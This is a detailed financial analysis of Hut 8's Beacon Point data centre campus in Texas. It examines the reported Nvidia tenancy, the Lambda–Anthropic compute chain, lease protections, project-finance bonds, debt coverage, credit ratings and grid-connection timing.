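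Commercial leases usually require a tenant to give notice of renewal well before the term ends, and many do not let a tenant renew while it is in default. With 18 months' notice, Hut 8 would know by early 2041 whether it needed a new tenant for the first building, and would have time to find one and plan a refit. If the lease required only six months, Hut 8 could easily end up with an empty building.

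## Checking who the tenant is and who will use the campus

Whether the rent is paid, now or in the 2040s, depends on who the tenant is. The tenant is very probably Nvidia. The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal have both named it, each citing unnamed sources, but neither Nvidia nor Hut 8 confirmed the Financial Times report when it appeared.

### Hut 8's description of the tenant

Hut 8 described the tenant most carefully on June 4, the day it launched the first-phase bond sale. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of that date calls the tenant "a high-investment-grade company (i.e., rated AA- or higher)". This description deserves more weight than one in a press release, because Hut 8's chief legal officer signed the filing and investors were about to lend $4.25 billion against the lease.

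On its August results call, held after the Financial Times report, Hut 8 (2026) still referred only to an "existing customer" in its prepared remarks. Genoot added that this was a different customer from the one at River Bend, where the cloud company Fluidstack holds the lease and Google backs the payments.

The AA− threshold narrows the list of candidates but does not identify the tenant, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had ratings in that range in 2025. Genoot told analysts in May that "you guys know who it is", because few companies with strong balance sheets would sign for 352 MW.

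Hut 8's not naming the tenant is weak evidence of who the tenant is. On the May call, Genoot said the company had decided to stop publicizing its tenants whether or not they wanted to be named, partly because its private competitors don't announce their deals. Hut 8 did not name its December tenant either. The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* attributes the silence to a confidentiality clause of the kind that large cloud companies often require, which may also be right.

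### The evidence for Nvidia

The Financial Times had five sources, which is a lot for a story about one lease. When Reuters asked Nvidia about the story, a spokesperson said the company was working with "ecosystem partners" to deploy its DSX architecture. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that the report is true, because large companies often decline to comment on false reports too.

A month later, on August 31, The Wall Street Journal also identified Nvidia as the leaseholder. Its story, as The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* recounts, was about a different contract, under which the AI developer Anthropic would buy computing at the site. Because the Journal was reporting on a different contract, it may have had different sources from the Financial Times. But some people could have spoken to both papers, so the second report is good but not fully independent support.

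The building's design is also consistent with Nvidia being the tenant. In its July announcement, Hut 8 says it redesigned the building to Nvidia's DSX template, among other changes, to meet the tenant's "evolving requirements". But any company planning to fill the halls with Nvidia chips might have asked for the same design.

The best reason to doubt that Nvidia is the tenant is the May call. Steve Glagola, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, asked how Nvidia's role related to the tenant. Genoot called Nvidia "our technology partner" and then spoke of the tenant as if it were a different company, saying it had a right of first offer on the rest of the campus (a chance to make an offer before Hut 8 went to others). John Todaro of Needham, another investment bank, asked whether Hut 8 had avoided the word "hyperscaler", the usual term for the largest cloud operators, because a new kind of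 customer was entering the market. Genoot began his answer with "No", though a chip supplier renting a campus for its own customers would seem to be a new kind of customer.

Genoot had just explained that he wanted to keep the tenant's name private, so he could hardly have told Glagola that Nvidia was both partner and tenant. His answers fit poorly with Nvidia being the tenant, but they don't outweigh the specific accounts of the deal in two newspapers.

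Nvidia's financial statements offer another test. US accounting rules require a company to disclose significant leases it has signed that have not yet begun. Both Beacon Point leases probably fall in Nvidia's fiscal quarter from late April to late July 2026. Companies usually report one total for such leases without naming the landlords, so a large figure would be consistent with the Beacon Point leases but wouldn't prove that Nvidia signed them. A total too small to include $19.6 billion would cast serious doubt on the newspapers' account.

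### The reported chain from Hut 8 to Anthropic

According to the Journal's sources, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has agreed to pay $35 billion over six years for computing from Lambda, a "neocloud" (a newer kind of cloud company that buys AI chips and rents out the computing). The deal covers about 350 MW at a site in Nueces County. Nvidia would lease the building from Hut 8 and give Lambda access to it. Lambda would install chips bought from Nvidia and sell the computing to Anthropic.

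The evidence for each link is uneven:

| Link | Known terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 leases the campus to a company rated AA− or higher | two 15-year leases, $19.6 billion | Hut 8's announcements and filings |
| The tenant is Nvidia | same leases | unnamed sources in two newspapers |
| Lambda gets access to the site from Nvidia | payment not disclosed | the Journal's report |
| Lambda installs chips bought from Nvidia | price not reported | the Journal's report |
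| Anthropic buys computing from Lambda | $35 billion over six years, about 350 MW | unnamed sources in the Journal |
| Nvidia has invested in Lambda | joined a $480 million funding round in February 2025 | Lambda's own account |

The 350 MW is almost exactly the size of one Beacon Point building. The Energy Mag points out that it is not clear from the reports whether Anthropic will use only that building or eventually more of the campus. If Anthropic uses only one building, the other 352 MW has a tenant but no publicly reported user.

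The Journal's account also makes Hut 8's business look less diversified. In May, Patrick Moley of the investment bank Piper Sandler asked whether the Beacon Point tenant might be an extension of Hut 8's relationship with Anthropic, Google and Fluidstack. Genoot said the lease was "net new growth" and welcomed "another partner". That can still be true of the tenant, but Anthropic is also Hut 8's partner at River Bend. If it uses all of River Bend's 245 MW and one building at Beacon Point, it will be the final customer for about 63 percent of the two campuses' IT capacity, even though different companies would owe or back the rent at each.

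### Why the $35 billion cannot be added to the rent

Anthropic would pay Lambda $35 billion for computing, while Hut 8 could collect at most $50.2 billion in rent for the buildings. Adding the two would count some of the same dollars twice, because Lambda would use part of Anthropic's money to pay Nvidia for the site, and Nvidia would pay Hut 8 its rent. Hut 8 gets no share of the $35 billion on top of the rent.

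The rent for one Beacon Point building is also much smaller than Anthropic's payments to Lambda, which average about $5.8 billion a year. On the rent schedule estimated earlier, a building costs about $3.4 billion over its first six lease years, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic would pay Lambda over six years. The rest of Anthropic's payments has to cover the chips, electricity, network and staff, plus any profit for the companies in between.

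That ratio fits a remark Genoot relayed in May. A large data center operator had told him that the building cost little compared with the economics of the computing, and that the real risk was a delay that would leave "tens of billion dollar of chips sitting idle".

The contracts also differ in length. If Anthropic's six-year contract began with the first building's lease, it would end in about 2033, leaving nine years of the lease's base term. The tenant would still owe about $6.4 billion on that building, or 65 percent of the base rent. Anthropic might extend its contract, or Lambda might find another customer, but the first chips would be about six years old by then, and the next user would probably want new ones.

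The companies have not disclosed who would carry this risk. If Nvidia required Lambda to commit for all 15 years, Lambda would have to find a new customer or pay for empty space, and Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 the rent if Lambda could not pay. If Lambda's commitment also ends after six years, Nvidia will have to find the next user itself.

### What happens to the rent if Lambda fails

In a sublease, a tenant rents some or all of its space to someone else but remains the tenant. Suppose Nvidia subleases the first building to Lambda, and Lambda goes bankrupt in the fourth lease year. Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 about $577 million for that year, but it would lose Lambda's payments and have to look for another subtenant. Hut 8 would normally have no claim against Lambda, and would not need one while Nvidia kept paying.

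The reports do not establish that Nvidia's arrangement with Lambda is strictly a sublease. Nvidia could instead sell Lambda a right to use the data halls under a service contract. The result for Hut 8 should be much the same, as long as Nvidia's own lease stays in place.

An assignment is riskier for the landlord because the tenant transfers its lease to another company, but the original tenant normally remains liable for the rent unless the landlord releases it. If Hut 8 let Nvidia assign the lease to Lambda and released Nvidia, a much smaller company would owe the rent and Nvidia's AA− rating would no longer support the lease.

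Lawyers who arrange data center bonds try to keep leases from passing to less creditworthy tenants. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) advises landlords to require their consent before a tenant assigns a lease to an unaffiliated company, and to apply an objective test of that company's credit rating or net worth. It also recommends keeping the original guarantor bound unless the new tenant meets the same requirements.

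Oracle's leases at a large campus in Michigan, which has a different landlord, restrict assignment more than subleasing. According to the rating agency KBRA (2026), the landlord's consent to a sublease is needed only if the subtenant is an affiliate of the landlord, so Oracle can bring in other users fairly freely. Oracle's subsidiary can assign a lease to an affiliate without consent, but assigning one to an outside company requires the landlord's written consent, which makes it much harder for Oracle to transfer its obligations.

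Beacon Point may have similar rules, but Hut 8 did not describe any in its lease announcements. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of July 20 included the press release but not the lease. In a June 4 filing, Hut 8 referred to the first lease "as amended" but did not describe the amendment in the body of the filing.

Genoot did disclose that Hut 8's leases have "no termination for convenience", so a tenant cannot end its lease simply because its own customer has left. If Nvidia is the tenant, it could not return the building to Hut 8 just because Anthropic's six years were over. The term does not rule out termination for other reasons, such as a serious failure by the landlord.

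### Which company is legally bound

A credit rating applies to a particular company, and large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so a landlord usually cannot collect its unpaid rent from the parent company unless the parent has guaranteed the lease. If an Nvidia subsidiary with few assets signed the Beacon Point leases and Nvidia gave no guarantee, Nvidia's rating would give Hut 8 little protection.

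In Oracle's Michigan deal, Oracle America Cloud Services LLC signed the four leases and its parent, Oracle Corporation, guaranteed them, which is the usual solution. Google's backing serves a similar purpose for Fluidstack at River Bend, although Google is not Fluidstack's parent.

Hut 8's June 4 wording suggests a simpler arrangement at Beacon Point. Hut 8 applied the AA− rating to the tenant itself and did not mention a guarantor. Read literally, this means the rated company signed the lease, so Hut 8 needs no parent guarantee. Clifford Chance reads the deal the same way, contrasting Beacon Point, where a highly rated company leases the space directly, with River Bend, where such a company guarantees an unrated tenant. The firm lists other data center financings among its recent work, so it probably did not work on this deal.

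The precise wording matters because Hut 8 uses terms more loosely when it speaks to investors. On the May call, Genoot described both River Bend and Beacon Point as leases with investment-grade counterparties, even though River Bend's tenant has no rating of its own, so "counterparty" as he used it can include a guarantor. It is harder to read "Tenant" that way in the June filing because Hut 8 defined it there as a legal term, but the company could still have used the word loosely for a corporate group. The signature page of the lease would show which entity is the tenant.

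The tenant seems unlikely to be an unguaranteed subsidiary, because the first-phase bonds are rated investment grade and depend on its rent. Clifford Chance calls the parent guarantee the foundation of such a structure when the tenant is unrated, and recommends that the parent sign it when the lease is signed. In some weaker deals, the parent's support starts only when rent does, so bondholders are without it during construction.

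Hut 8 also described the tenant's rating only as of June 4, 2026. Rating agencies can lower a rating at any point in a 15-year term. Hut 8 mentions no protection against that in its lease announcements, such as a requirement that the tenant post a deposit after a downgrade. The tenant would still owe the same rent after a downgrade, but there would be less confidence that it could pay.

### The case for Nvidia as a tenant

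Nvidia is renting a gigawatt campus and letting another company run it. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia's customers need powered buildings before they can use its chips, and many cannot secure those buildings alone. To borrow billions of dollars, a landlord needs a tenant whose promise to pay rent for 15 years will satisfy lenders, and Lambda is much less likely to qualify than Nvidia.

According to Data Center Frontier, this is the main attraction of the reported arrangement. Nvidia's credit helps Hut 8 finance construction, and smaller cloud companies get space without signing multibillion-dollar leases. Nvidia gains more buyers for its chips and more sites built to its own design. If the chips in one building cost tens of billions of dollars, Nvidia could consider $3.4 billion of rent over six years a reasonable price for enabling the sale, especially if Lambda paid most of it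 back.

The Next Web reports that Google has similarly guaranteed $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier, while promoting its own AI chips as an alternative to Nvidia's. Hut 8 may therefore depend on a chip supplier's credit at both campuses, Google's at River Bend and Nvidia's at Beacon Point.

The two suppliers take on different risks. Google has to pay only if Fluidstack does not, while Nvidia would owe rent from the start, whether or not Lambda was ready to use the building. In return, Nvidia would control the site and could look for another cloud company if Lambda failed.

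### The worry about circular finance

Critics worry that Nvidia is helping create demand for its own products. Nvidia has invested in Lambda and would sell it chips and provide the building to run them in. If Lambda spends Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, some of Nvidia's sales are its own cash coming back. The Next Web similarly notes that Nvidia designed the architecture at Beacon Point, is expected to supply the chips and now appears to be paying the rent.

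The known investment in Lambda is too small to explain the sales. The whole February 2025 round, from Nvidia and others, raised $480 million, about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay. Most of the money for Lambda's chips must come from elsewhere, probably from lenders who expect Anthropic to pay its bills.

But Nvidia also has ties to Anthropic, which weakens that reply. In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, or as much as 29 percent of the value of the reported Lambda contract. Anthropic can spend that money on anything, and its payments to Lambda would be spread over six years, so nobody can trace particular dollars around the loop. Still, Nvidia is an investor at two points in the chain and a supplier at two others.

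A better defense is that circular payments do no harm if people outside the circle want the product. Suppliers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment. If businesses and consumers pay Anthropic enough for its models, Anthropic can pay Lambda, and everyone further up the chain gets paid from real sales. If they don't, Nvidia's investments could lose value and its chip orders could shrink while it still owed rent on a building nobody wanted to use.

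The circularity matters less to Hut 8 than to Nvidia's shareholders, because Nvidia owes the rent regardless of where its revenue came from. Hut 8's risk is that the slump most likely to leave the building empty would also hurt Nvidia. An ordinary tenant, such as a bank with a data center, might stay healthy while AI spending fell, but Nvidia would be more exposed.

Nvidia could keep paying rent on Beacon Point through a very bad year. Rent on the whole campus peaks at about $1.6 billion a year during the base terms. That is a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, which was about $130 billion and came before much of the recent growth in AI.

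The larger concern is how many similar promises Nvidia makes. The Next Web cites a report that Nvidia was in talks to backstop $250 billion of OpenAI's debt, more than twelve times the base rent at Beacon Point. It also mentions that Nvidia received a $2.1 billion warrant (a right to buy shares) in IREN, another data center company, as part of a 5-gigawatt agreement. A company that could easily pay for one empty campus might struggle if it had guaranteed dozens, which would probably all be in trouble at the same time.

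## How the tenant's credit pays for construction

Hut 8 could not have borrowed enough to build the first building based on its own business. On its August results call, Hut 8 (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $74.9 million and a net loss of $177.1 million, most of it from a fall in the price of bitcoin. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $300 million, well below the $462 million a year in interest on the bonds for River Bend and the first Beacon Point building. Investors accepted investment-grade rates on both sets of bonds because other companies have promised the rent that will repay the bonds.

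### From a lease to a building

The borrower is Beacon Point DC LLC, a project company that Hut 8 wholly owns. It holds the site and the first lease, and is responsible for constructing the building and collecting the rent. This arrangement is called project finance because lenders rely on the income of one project instead of the developer's whole business.

The lease comes first because it gives an unbuilt data center 15 years of predictable income. The project company then sells bonds against that income and puts the money into accounts it can use only for construction, reserves and a few other stated purposes. At the end of June, Hut 8 had about $6.8 billion of restricted cash, mostly in such accounts for its two AI campuses, and only $233.6 million it was free to spend. When the tenant starts paying rent, the project company uses that money to pay interest and then to repay the bonds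 in instalments. In most such deals, it must pay the lenders and refill its reserves before sending anything to the owner.

Bondholders have first-priority liens on the project's assets, so they are repaid before other creditors if the project fails. If the tenant stopped paying in 2035, for example, the bondholders could take over the building and lease it to someone else. Hut 8 would lose the building and all its future rent, but the bonds are non-recourse, so the bondholders could not claim its other assets, such as its bitcoin or its share of River Bend.

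The separation also protects lenders from Hut 8. Sean Glennan, the company's chief financial officer, described the project companies in August as "bankruptcy remote", which means they are legally structured so that the parent's failure should not bankrupt them too. That matters a good deal to someone making a 16-year loan, because Hut 8's results still swing with the price of bitcoin.

### The first-phase bonds

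The project company closed the $4.25 billion bond sale on June 9. The bonds pay 6.129 percent a year, 1.65 percentage points more than US government bonds (Treasuries) yielded when investors agreed on the price. The Treasury yield, about 4.48 percent, made up nearly three-quarters of the interest rate and had nothing to do with Hut 8 or its tenant. Investors charged the other 1.65 points, about $70 million a year, for the project's risk.

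According to Hut 8, the borrowed money pays for six data halls with 352 MW of IT capacity, a substation, reserves for debt payments, and fees. Interest on the full amount is about $260 million a year and began accruing more than a year before any rent is due. If the first hall opens on schedule in the third quarter of 2027, the project company will have incurred $275 million to $340 million of interest by then.

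Hut 8 earns back some of the borrowing cost by investing money it has not yet spent. The accounts for both campuses earned $27.1 million in the second quarter. Glennan acknowledged the cost of borrowing everything at the start but thought it worth paying, because Hut 8 will not have to go back to investors with a half-finished building. That seems right as long as construction stays within budget, since a developer that runs out of money partway through has very little bargaining power.

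The $4.25 billion principal is repaid in 26 instalments, one every six months from May 2030 to November 30, 2042.

### How well the rent covers the debt

Lenders measure a loan's safety with the debt service coverage ratio, or cover, which is the income available in a year divided by the interest and principal due that year. A ratio of 1 means every dollar of that income goes to the lenders. At 1.25, income could fall by a fifth before the borrower missed a payment.

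The real cover depends on the size of each instalment. As an illustration, suppose that all 26 payments are equal, as on an ordinary home mortgage. The payment A on a loan P, with interest rate i per period and n periods, is

A = P × i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is $4.25 billion, i is half of 6.129 percent, and n is 26. Each payment comes to about $239.5 million, or $479 million a year. Set against the rent schedule estimated earlier, and treating all the rent as available for debt, that gives:

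| | Rent | Debt payments | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lease year, interest only | $528 million | $260 million | 2.03 |
| Third lease year's rent, full repayments | $560 million | $479 million | 1.17 |
| Average over the base term | $655 million | $479 million | 1.37 |
| Fifteenth lease year | $799 million | $479 million | 1.67 |

Cover is lowest in 2030, when repayments start. It is 1.17 then, so rent could fall about 14 percent short before the project company had to use its reserves. If the six halls are the same size, each provides slightly more than that share of the rent, so cover would drop below 1 if a single hall still earned nothing in 2030. That hall would have to be more than two years late by then.

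The lenders could avoid low cover in the early years by letting the payments rise with the rent. If each year's payments were the same share of that year's rent, cover would stay at about 1.37 throughout. Annual payments would begin near $409 million and reach about $583 million at the end. Project lenders often structure repayments this way, so the 1.17 may well be too low for the early years and the 1.67 too high for the last ones.

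A cover ratio helps with small problems, such as an unexpected repair bill or a hall that opens late. It offers much less protection against losing the only tenant, which would cut the rent to zero.

Genoot considered the four-year wait before repayments an improvement on River Bend, where repayments begin after two years. The wait leaves Hut 8 with more cash in the first years of the lease, when rent is lowest, but the project company pays interest on the full $4.25 billion for longer. With equal annual payments, starting repayments in May 2028 would have cut each year's payment to about $437 million and saved roughly $190 million of interest over the life of the bonds.

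The slow start also keeps lenders exposed for a long time. With equal payments from 2030, the project company would still owe about $3.3 billion at the end of 2033, around when Anthropic's reported six-year contract would end if it began with the lease. Half the principal would remain unpaid until late 2037. So the bondholders need the tenant to honor its 15-year lease whatever happens to the companies that use the building.

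### The bond date and the renewals

If the first hall opens on schedule, its 15-year base term will end in the third quarter of 2042, two to five months before the last bond payment.

The gap may not exist. If the 15 years run separately for each hall, or start when the whole building is complete, the tenant will still owe rent in November 2042. An extra committed year would cover that date however the 15 years are counted, and might also explain the $1.6 billion unaccounted for in Hut 8's December totals. At worst, only the final instalment, about $240 million if the payments are equal, would fall outside the base term, and the project company could set that money aside in advance.

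River Bend has a similar timetable. In August, Hut 8's head of investor relations said the River Bend bonds run for 16 and a half years to cover construction and the entire 15-year lease. The Beacon Point bonds last almost exactly as long.

Lenders therefore don't need the tenant to renew, but renewal matters a great deal to Hut 8's shareholders. If the debt is repaid in equal payments, the first lease would leave the owner about $3 billion over the base term, before overheads and tax. If the tenant then used all three renewal options at the rent implied by Hut 8's totals, it would pay another $15.3 billion, and the owner would have no bonds left to repay. In that case, about five-sixths of the owner's undiscounted cash from this building would arrive after year 15.

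Discounted at 10.6 percent, the renewals on one lease are worth only about $1.6 billion on the day the lease starts, but that is still large compared with the owner's share of the base rent. A bondholder can therefore reasonably ignore the part of the $50.2 billion headline figure that lies beyond the base terms, but a shareholder who did so would leave out a large part of what the company owns.

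### Why an AA− tenant produces Baa2 bonds

Moody's rates the bonds Baa2, its equivalent of BBB and the second-lowest step of investment grade. The tenant's own rating is at least five steps higher. A guarantee from the tenant would have brought the bonds' rating close to its own, but the tenant has only promised to pay rent once the building is finished.

KBRA's analysis of the Oracle-leased campus in Michigan goes through the same problem in detail. The developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone are building that campus with $14 billion of bonds, which KBRA rates BBB. It describes construction risk as elevated, because the project is so large and could run into delays or shortages of equipment and labor. It then lists what reduces the risk:

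- The developers have all the key permits and have ordered the equipment.
- Contingency money makes up about 12.4 percent of the budget. Replacing the main contractor would cost an estimated 7 to 13 percent of the maximum construction price, so the contingency would cover most or all of that.
- Related's parent company gives a limited guaranty during construction.
- Rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle cannot leave because a building is late.

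The last item matters most for the value of a tenant's credit. A tenant with a perfect rating is little use to lenders if it can withhold rent or end the lease when the landlord misses a deadline. KBRA also gives weight to two facts about the period after opening: Oracle has to maintain the buildings, including their structure, at its own expense, and the bonds do not rely on Oracle renewing its lease.

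Beacon Point has the same triple-net structure and apparently does not depend on renewals either, but it differs on the guaranty. Hut 8 says that the parent company has no obligation under the Beacon Point bonds apart from ordinary-course matters. If so, bondholders have less support during construction than those of the Michigan project. Hut 8 also has less experience. Its head of investor relations told Genoot on the August call that the company "has not yet delivered projects of this scale".

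Another weakness is that Beacon Point DC LLC has only one property and one source of rent, whereas a large company that loses one customer or has a fire at one site can pay its debts from the rest of its business. KBRA warns that it could lower the Michigan project's rating if damage or a forced sale of part of the campus reduced debt coverage, or if Oracle's credit weakened.

The two deals have equivalent ratings for different reasons. In 2025 S&P and Moody's both rated Oracle BBB or the equivalent, so the Michigan bonds are rated about the same as their tenant. KBRA says that an upgrade is unlikely during construction but could follow later if the tenant's credit improves, which suggests that Oracle's rating limits the bonds' rating. At Beacon Point the tenant's credit is well above Baa2, so the limit probably comes from the project. Moody's might therefore raise the rating once the building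 is finished and the tenant is paying, even if the tenant's credit stays the same.

The cover ratios suggest the same thing. KBRA expects average cover of only 1.14 in Michigan, while the equal-payment illustration for Beacon Point averages about 1.41 over the repayment years. Beacon Point appears to have both a stronger tenant and more spare income, yet its rating is no higher. Moody's may have marked it down heavily for construction and for a less experienced developer. But the comparison is only suggestive, because KBRA's ratio comes from its own rating case, which may use harsher assumptions, and the two agencies could disagree about how risky such projects are.

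Hut 8 called its June sale the largest and highest-rated investment-grade bond for the construction of a data center with a single sponsor. The Michigan sale was more than three times as large and had an equivalent rating from KBRA, but it has two sponsors.

### What River Bend adds

Hut 8 had used the same method two months earlier at its Louisiana campus, which gives a closer comparison than Michigan:

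| | River Bend | Beacon Point, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Amount | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Premium over Treasuries | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Rating | BBB− from S&P and Fitch | Baa2 from Moody's |
| Repayments begin | after two years | after four years |
| Source of rent | Fluidstack, with a Google backstop | a tenant rated AA− or higher |
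| Debt per megawatt of IT capacity | $13.3 million | $12.1 million |
| Debt as a share of base-term rent | 46% | 43% |

A stronger tenant appears to have earned a better rating and a smaller premium, but the saving was modest. A premium 0.20 points smaller saves $8.5 million a year on $4.25 billion. Treasury yields rose between the two sales and offset about two-thirds of that, so the interest rate fell by only 0.063 points, or less than $3 million a year.

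The comparison cannot show how much of the 0.20 points came from having an AA− company sign the lease directly, because too much else changed between the two deals. Beacon Point has about 7 percent less debt for each dollar of base rent, which would make its bonds safer with any tenant. Different agencies rated the two deals, and Moody's might have given River Bend a different grade from S&P and Fitch. The second sale also had buyers who already knew Hut 8 from the first. Glennan and Genoot credit the better terms to how they structured the deal, which could explain some of the improvement.

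The credit behind the two leases appears similar. In 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, had a rating in the same high range as the Beacon Point tenant. If the rating of the company ultimately backing the rent were all that mattered, River Bend's bonds should have done at least as well as Beacon Point's.

One likely difference is the form of the promise. EconoTimes describes Google's support as a backstop for the base term. That description doesn't make clear how much help lenders would get from Google before the base term begins, when the risk is greatest. A direct lease is also simpler, because a backstop always adds a step between a missed payment and the money. It is unclear how much of the 0.20 points comes from that simplicity.

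### Paying for the second building

The first-phase bonds finance only the first building. The second, which accounts for half of the $19.6 billion, needs separate financing, which Hut 8 had not yet raised when it reported its results in August, about two weeks after announcing the second lease. Glennan said that two of the company's three projects under construction were fully financed, which left only the second Beacon Point building without full financing.

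Steve Glagola of KBW asked how Hut 8 would pay for its equity in that building, the part of the cost covered by the owner instead of lenders. Genoot replied that if Hut 8 repeated the earlier structure, "we have the balance sheet to be able to support that". He added that the company was weighing different kinds of capital and would say more "in the coming weeks". Glennan had already told investors not to assume the next financing would look like the last.

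Hut 8 (2026) said in its November 4 summary of third-quarter results that it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity". Committed capacity normally means money that lenders have agreed to provide on request, as with a credit line. It could help pay for the second building, the December project, or sites that have no tenant yet. The phrase does not show whether Hut 8 has sold a second set of Beacon Point bonds, or at what rate.

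Hut 8 seems to have put little of its own money into the campus so far. Genoot said in August that the company spends "tens of millions" on land and early equipment for a project before it signs a lease, and that most spending comes later. He was describing Beacon Point and River Bend together and gave no total for either. If Hut 8 spent $50 million on Beacon Point before signing the lease, that would equal about 1 percent of the first-phase bonds.

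Lenders usually want the owner to put in much more of its own cash, so that it loses money before they do. Here the lease provides part of that protection. Discounted at the bond rate, the first building's base rent is worth about $6.1 billion on the day the lease starts, against $4.25 billion of debt. The difference of nearly $1.9 billion belongs to Hut 8, and most of it arose when the tenant signed. But at 10.6 percent the same rent is worth only about $4.5 billion, which leaves a cushion of $0.3 billion. Investors who think the project is risky enough to justify the higher rate might reasonably ask Hut 8 for more cash next time.

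If the second building also needs $4.25 billion and lenders provide 90 percent, Hut 8 would have to find the other $425 million, almost twice the unrestricted cash it had in June. It also owns bitcoin, though it has already pledged some as security for a $200 million loan. Genoot's confidence is more plausible if the next lenders require as small a contribution from Hut 8 as the last ones did.

The December lease may draw on the same money. EconoTimes reports that Hut 8 expects to meet its obligations on that project from the parent company's liquidity or the project's cash flows. Hut 8 is also probably paying American Bitcoin to clear the site. The monthly payments that secwatch.observer lists total up to $410.7 million over three years, an average of up to $11.4 million a month. Hut 8 does not expect to complete the new building until the second quarter of 2027.

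The second building has some advantages. It repeats a design that Hut 8 is already building for the same tenant, and the first-phase bonds pay for a substation on the property. If that substation is large enough for the whole campus, the second phase should cost less. The second-phase lenders would then need a firm right to use the substation, on which the first-phase bondholders have a lien, and lawyers for both groups would have to agree on what happens if only one project fails.

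### The "non-dilutive" claim

When a company issues new shares, it dilutes existing ones, so each represents a smaller part of the business. Hut 8 calls its financing model non-dilutive because it does not expect to issue shares to pay for the projects. The claim holds in that sense for the first building, for which bonds provide $4.25 billion. Raising that much by selling shares would have greatly diluted existing shareholders.

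Other costs of becoming an AI landlord have diluted shareholders, because Hut 8 pays employees partly in shares. General and administrative expenses in the second quarter were $45.9 million higher than a year earlier, and share-based pay made up $43.6 million of the increase. Genoot defended the spending as an investment in the ability to develop more campuses, which may be right.

In May the investment firm Coatue also converted a loan of $159.3 million, including accumulated interest, into about 9.7 million Hut 8 shares. That removed the last debt on which a lender could pursue the parent company. Coatue's loan was not part of the Beacon Point financing, so it doesn't contradict the claim about the project. But the parent company has no recourse debt, as Hut 8 points out, partly because Hut 8 issued new shares.

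Borrowing instead of issuing shares spares Hut 8's shareholders dilution, but bondholders are paid from the rent first. In the equal-payment illustration, lenders receive about 85 cents of each dollar of rent in the first full year of repayments. Shareholders therefore wait a long time for most of the rent, and they risk the tenant leaving just as the building becomes free of debt.

For the second building, the claim is still a forecast. Hut 8 could keep its promise by borrowing nearly the whole cost, using its own cash and bitcoin, or selling part of the project to an outside investor. Selling part of the project would leave the number of Hut 8 shares unchanged, but existing shareholders would own less of Beacon Point, an effect similar to dilution.

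### The refinancing claim

Hut 8's claim that the first-phase bonds remove refinancing risk at the project level is better supported. Many property loans leave a large balance due on the last day, and the owner has to borrow again to pay it. With such a loan, Beacon Point DC LLC could owe $4.25 billion in November 2042, just when a lender would want to know whether the tenant was staying. If the tenant had not renewed, a new loan might be expensive or impossible to get. The bonds are fully amortizing, so the rent should repay them by the final date without a new loan.

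The project company could still need more money if construction cost more than the bonds provide, and a lender asked to rescue a half-built data center could charge a very high interest rate. The project company also might not be able to make its payments if the tenant ended the lease because of a serious failure by the landlord. These construction and default risks could hurt bondholders in the same way as refinancing risk.

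The fixed interest rate also helps, because a rise in rates after June 2026 cannot increase payments on the first building's debt. Higher rates could still raise the second building's payments until Hut 8 fixes the terms of that debt, and the building's rent is already set. If Hut 8 borrowed another $4.25 billion on the same schedule but at a rate one percentage point higher, equal annual payments would rise from $479 million to about $507 million. Cover in the third lease year would fall from 1.17 to 1.11, and lenders might offer a smaller loan.

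## Checking that the campus can be delivered and the rent can start

Hut 8 has a tenant for both buildings and the money for the first, but it has not yet finished a data hall at Beacon Point. It has published target dates for the main steps but has said much less about what the tenant can do if Hut 8 misses them.

### From a signed lease to the first rent

A data center landlord normally has to get through five steps before rent starts:

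1. **Grid connection.** The utility and the developer complete the lines and the substation, and power reaches the campus. The industry calls this energization.
2. **Construction.** Contractors put up the building and install its electrical and cooling systems, partly while the grid work is still going on.
3. **Handover.** The developer tests a data hall at full load, usually with large electric heaters standing in for the computers, and then gives the tenant access.
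4. **Acceptance.** The tenant, or an engineer acting for both sides, confirms that the hall meets the specification in the lease.
5. **Start of rent.** This may be the day of acceptance, a date some weeks later that gives the tenant time to install its machines, or a date fixed in advance.

Hut 8 has announced dates for the first and third steps. It has not described the acceptance test or said which event starts the rent.

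| Event | Target | Latest update |
|---|---|---|
| First power to the campus | first quarter of 2027 | "on schedule" in July, same target in August |
| First hall, first building | third quarter of 2027 | same target in August, with the building and substation under construction |
| First hall, second building | second quarter of 2028 | site preparation under way in July |

The August updates come from the second-quarter results, where Hut 8 (2026) also reclassified the second building's 500 MW as "under construction". Two weeks earlier, Hut 8 had described only site preparation there, so the label doesn't mean the building is going up. On November 4, Hut 8 summarized its third quarter as one that "advances contracted projects toward delivery", but the summary gave no dates.

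First power should arrive three to nine months before the first hall is due. Hut 8 needs that time because it can't test cooling and backup systems at full load without a large supply of electricity. If power came in June 2027 instead of March, Hut 8 could still hand over a hall in September, but it would have little time to fix anything that failed a test.

The first hall is only one of six in the first building, and Hut 8 has not published dates for the other five. If the six halls are equal, each brings in about $88 million in its first year. If Hut 8 hands over one a month, the tenant would pay about $418 million in the first 12 months, compared with $528 million if all six opened together.

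### Power: AEP Texas and ERCOT

Hut 8's agreement with AEP Texas covers "electric delivery service" for the full 1,000 MW, and Hut 8 says the second lease needs no capacity beyond that. AEP Texas does not sell electricity, so someone has to buy power from a supplier, and the tenant would normally pay for it. Hut 8 has not said whether AEP Texas must connect the site by a particular date or pay anything if it is late.

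The wider grid may still be unable to carry the load after a utility agrees to build a connection. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, studies whether it can serve large new customers before they connect. ERCOT can also order cuts in demand during an emergency. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their use when the grid runs short.

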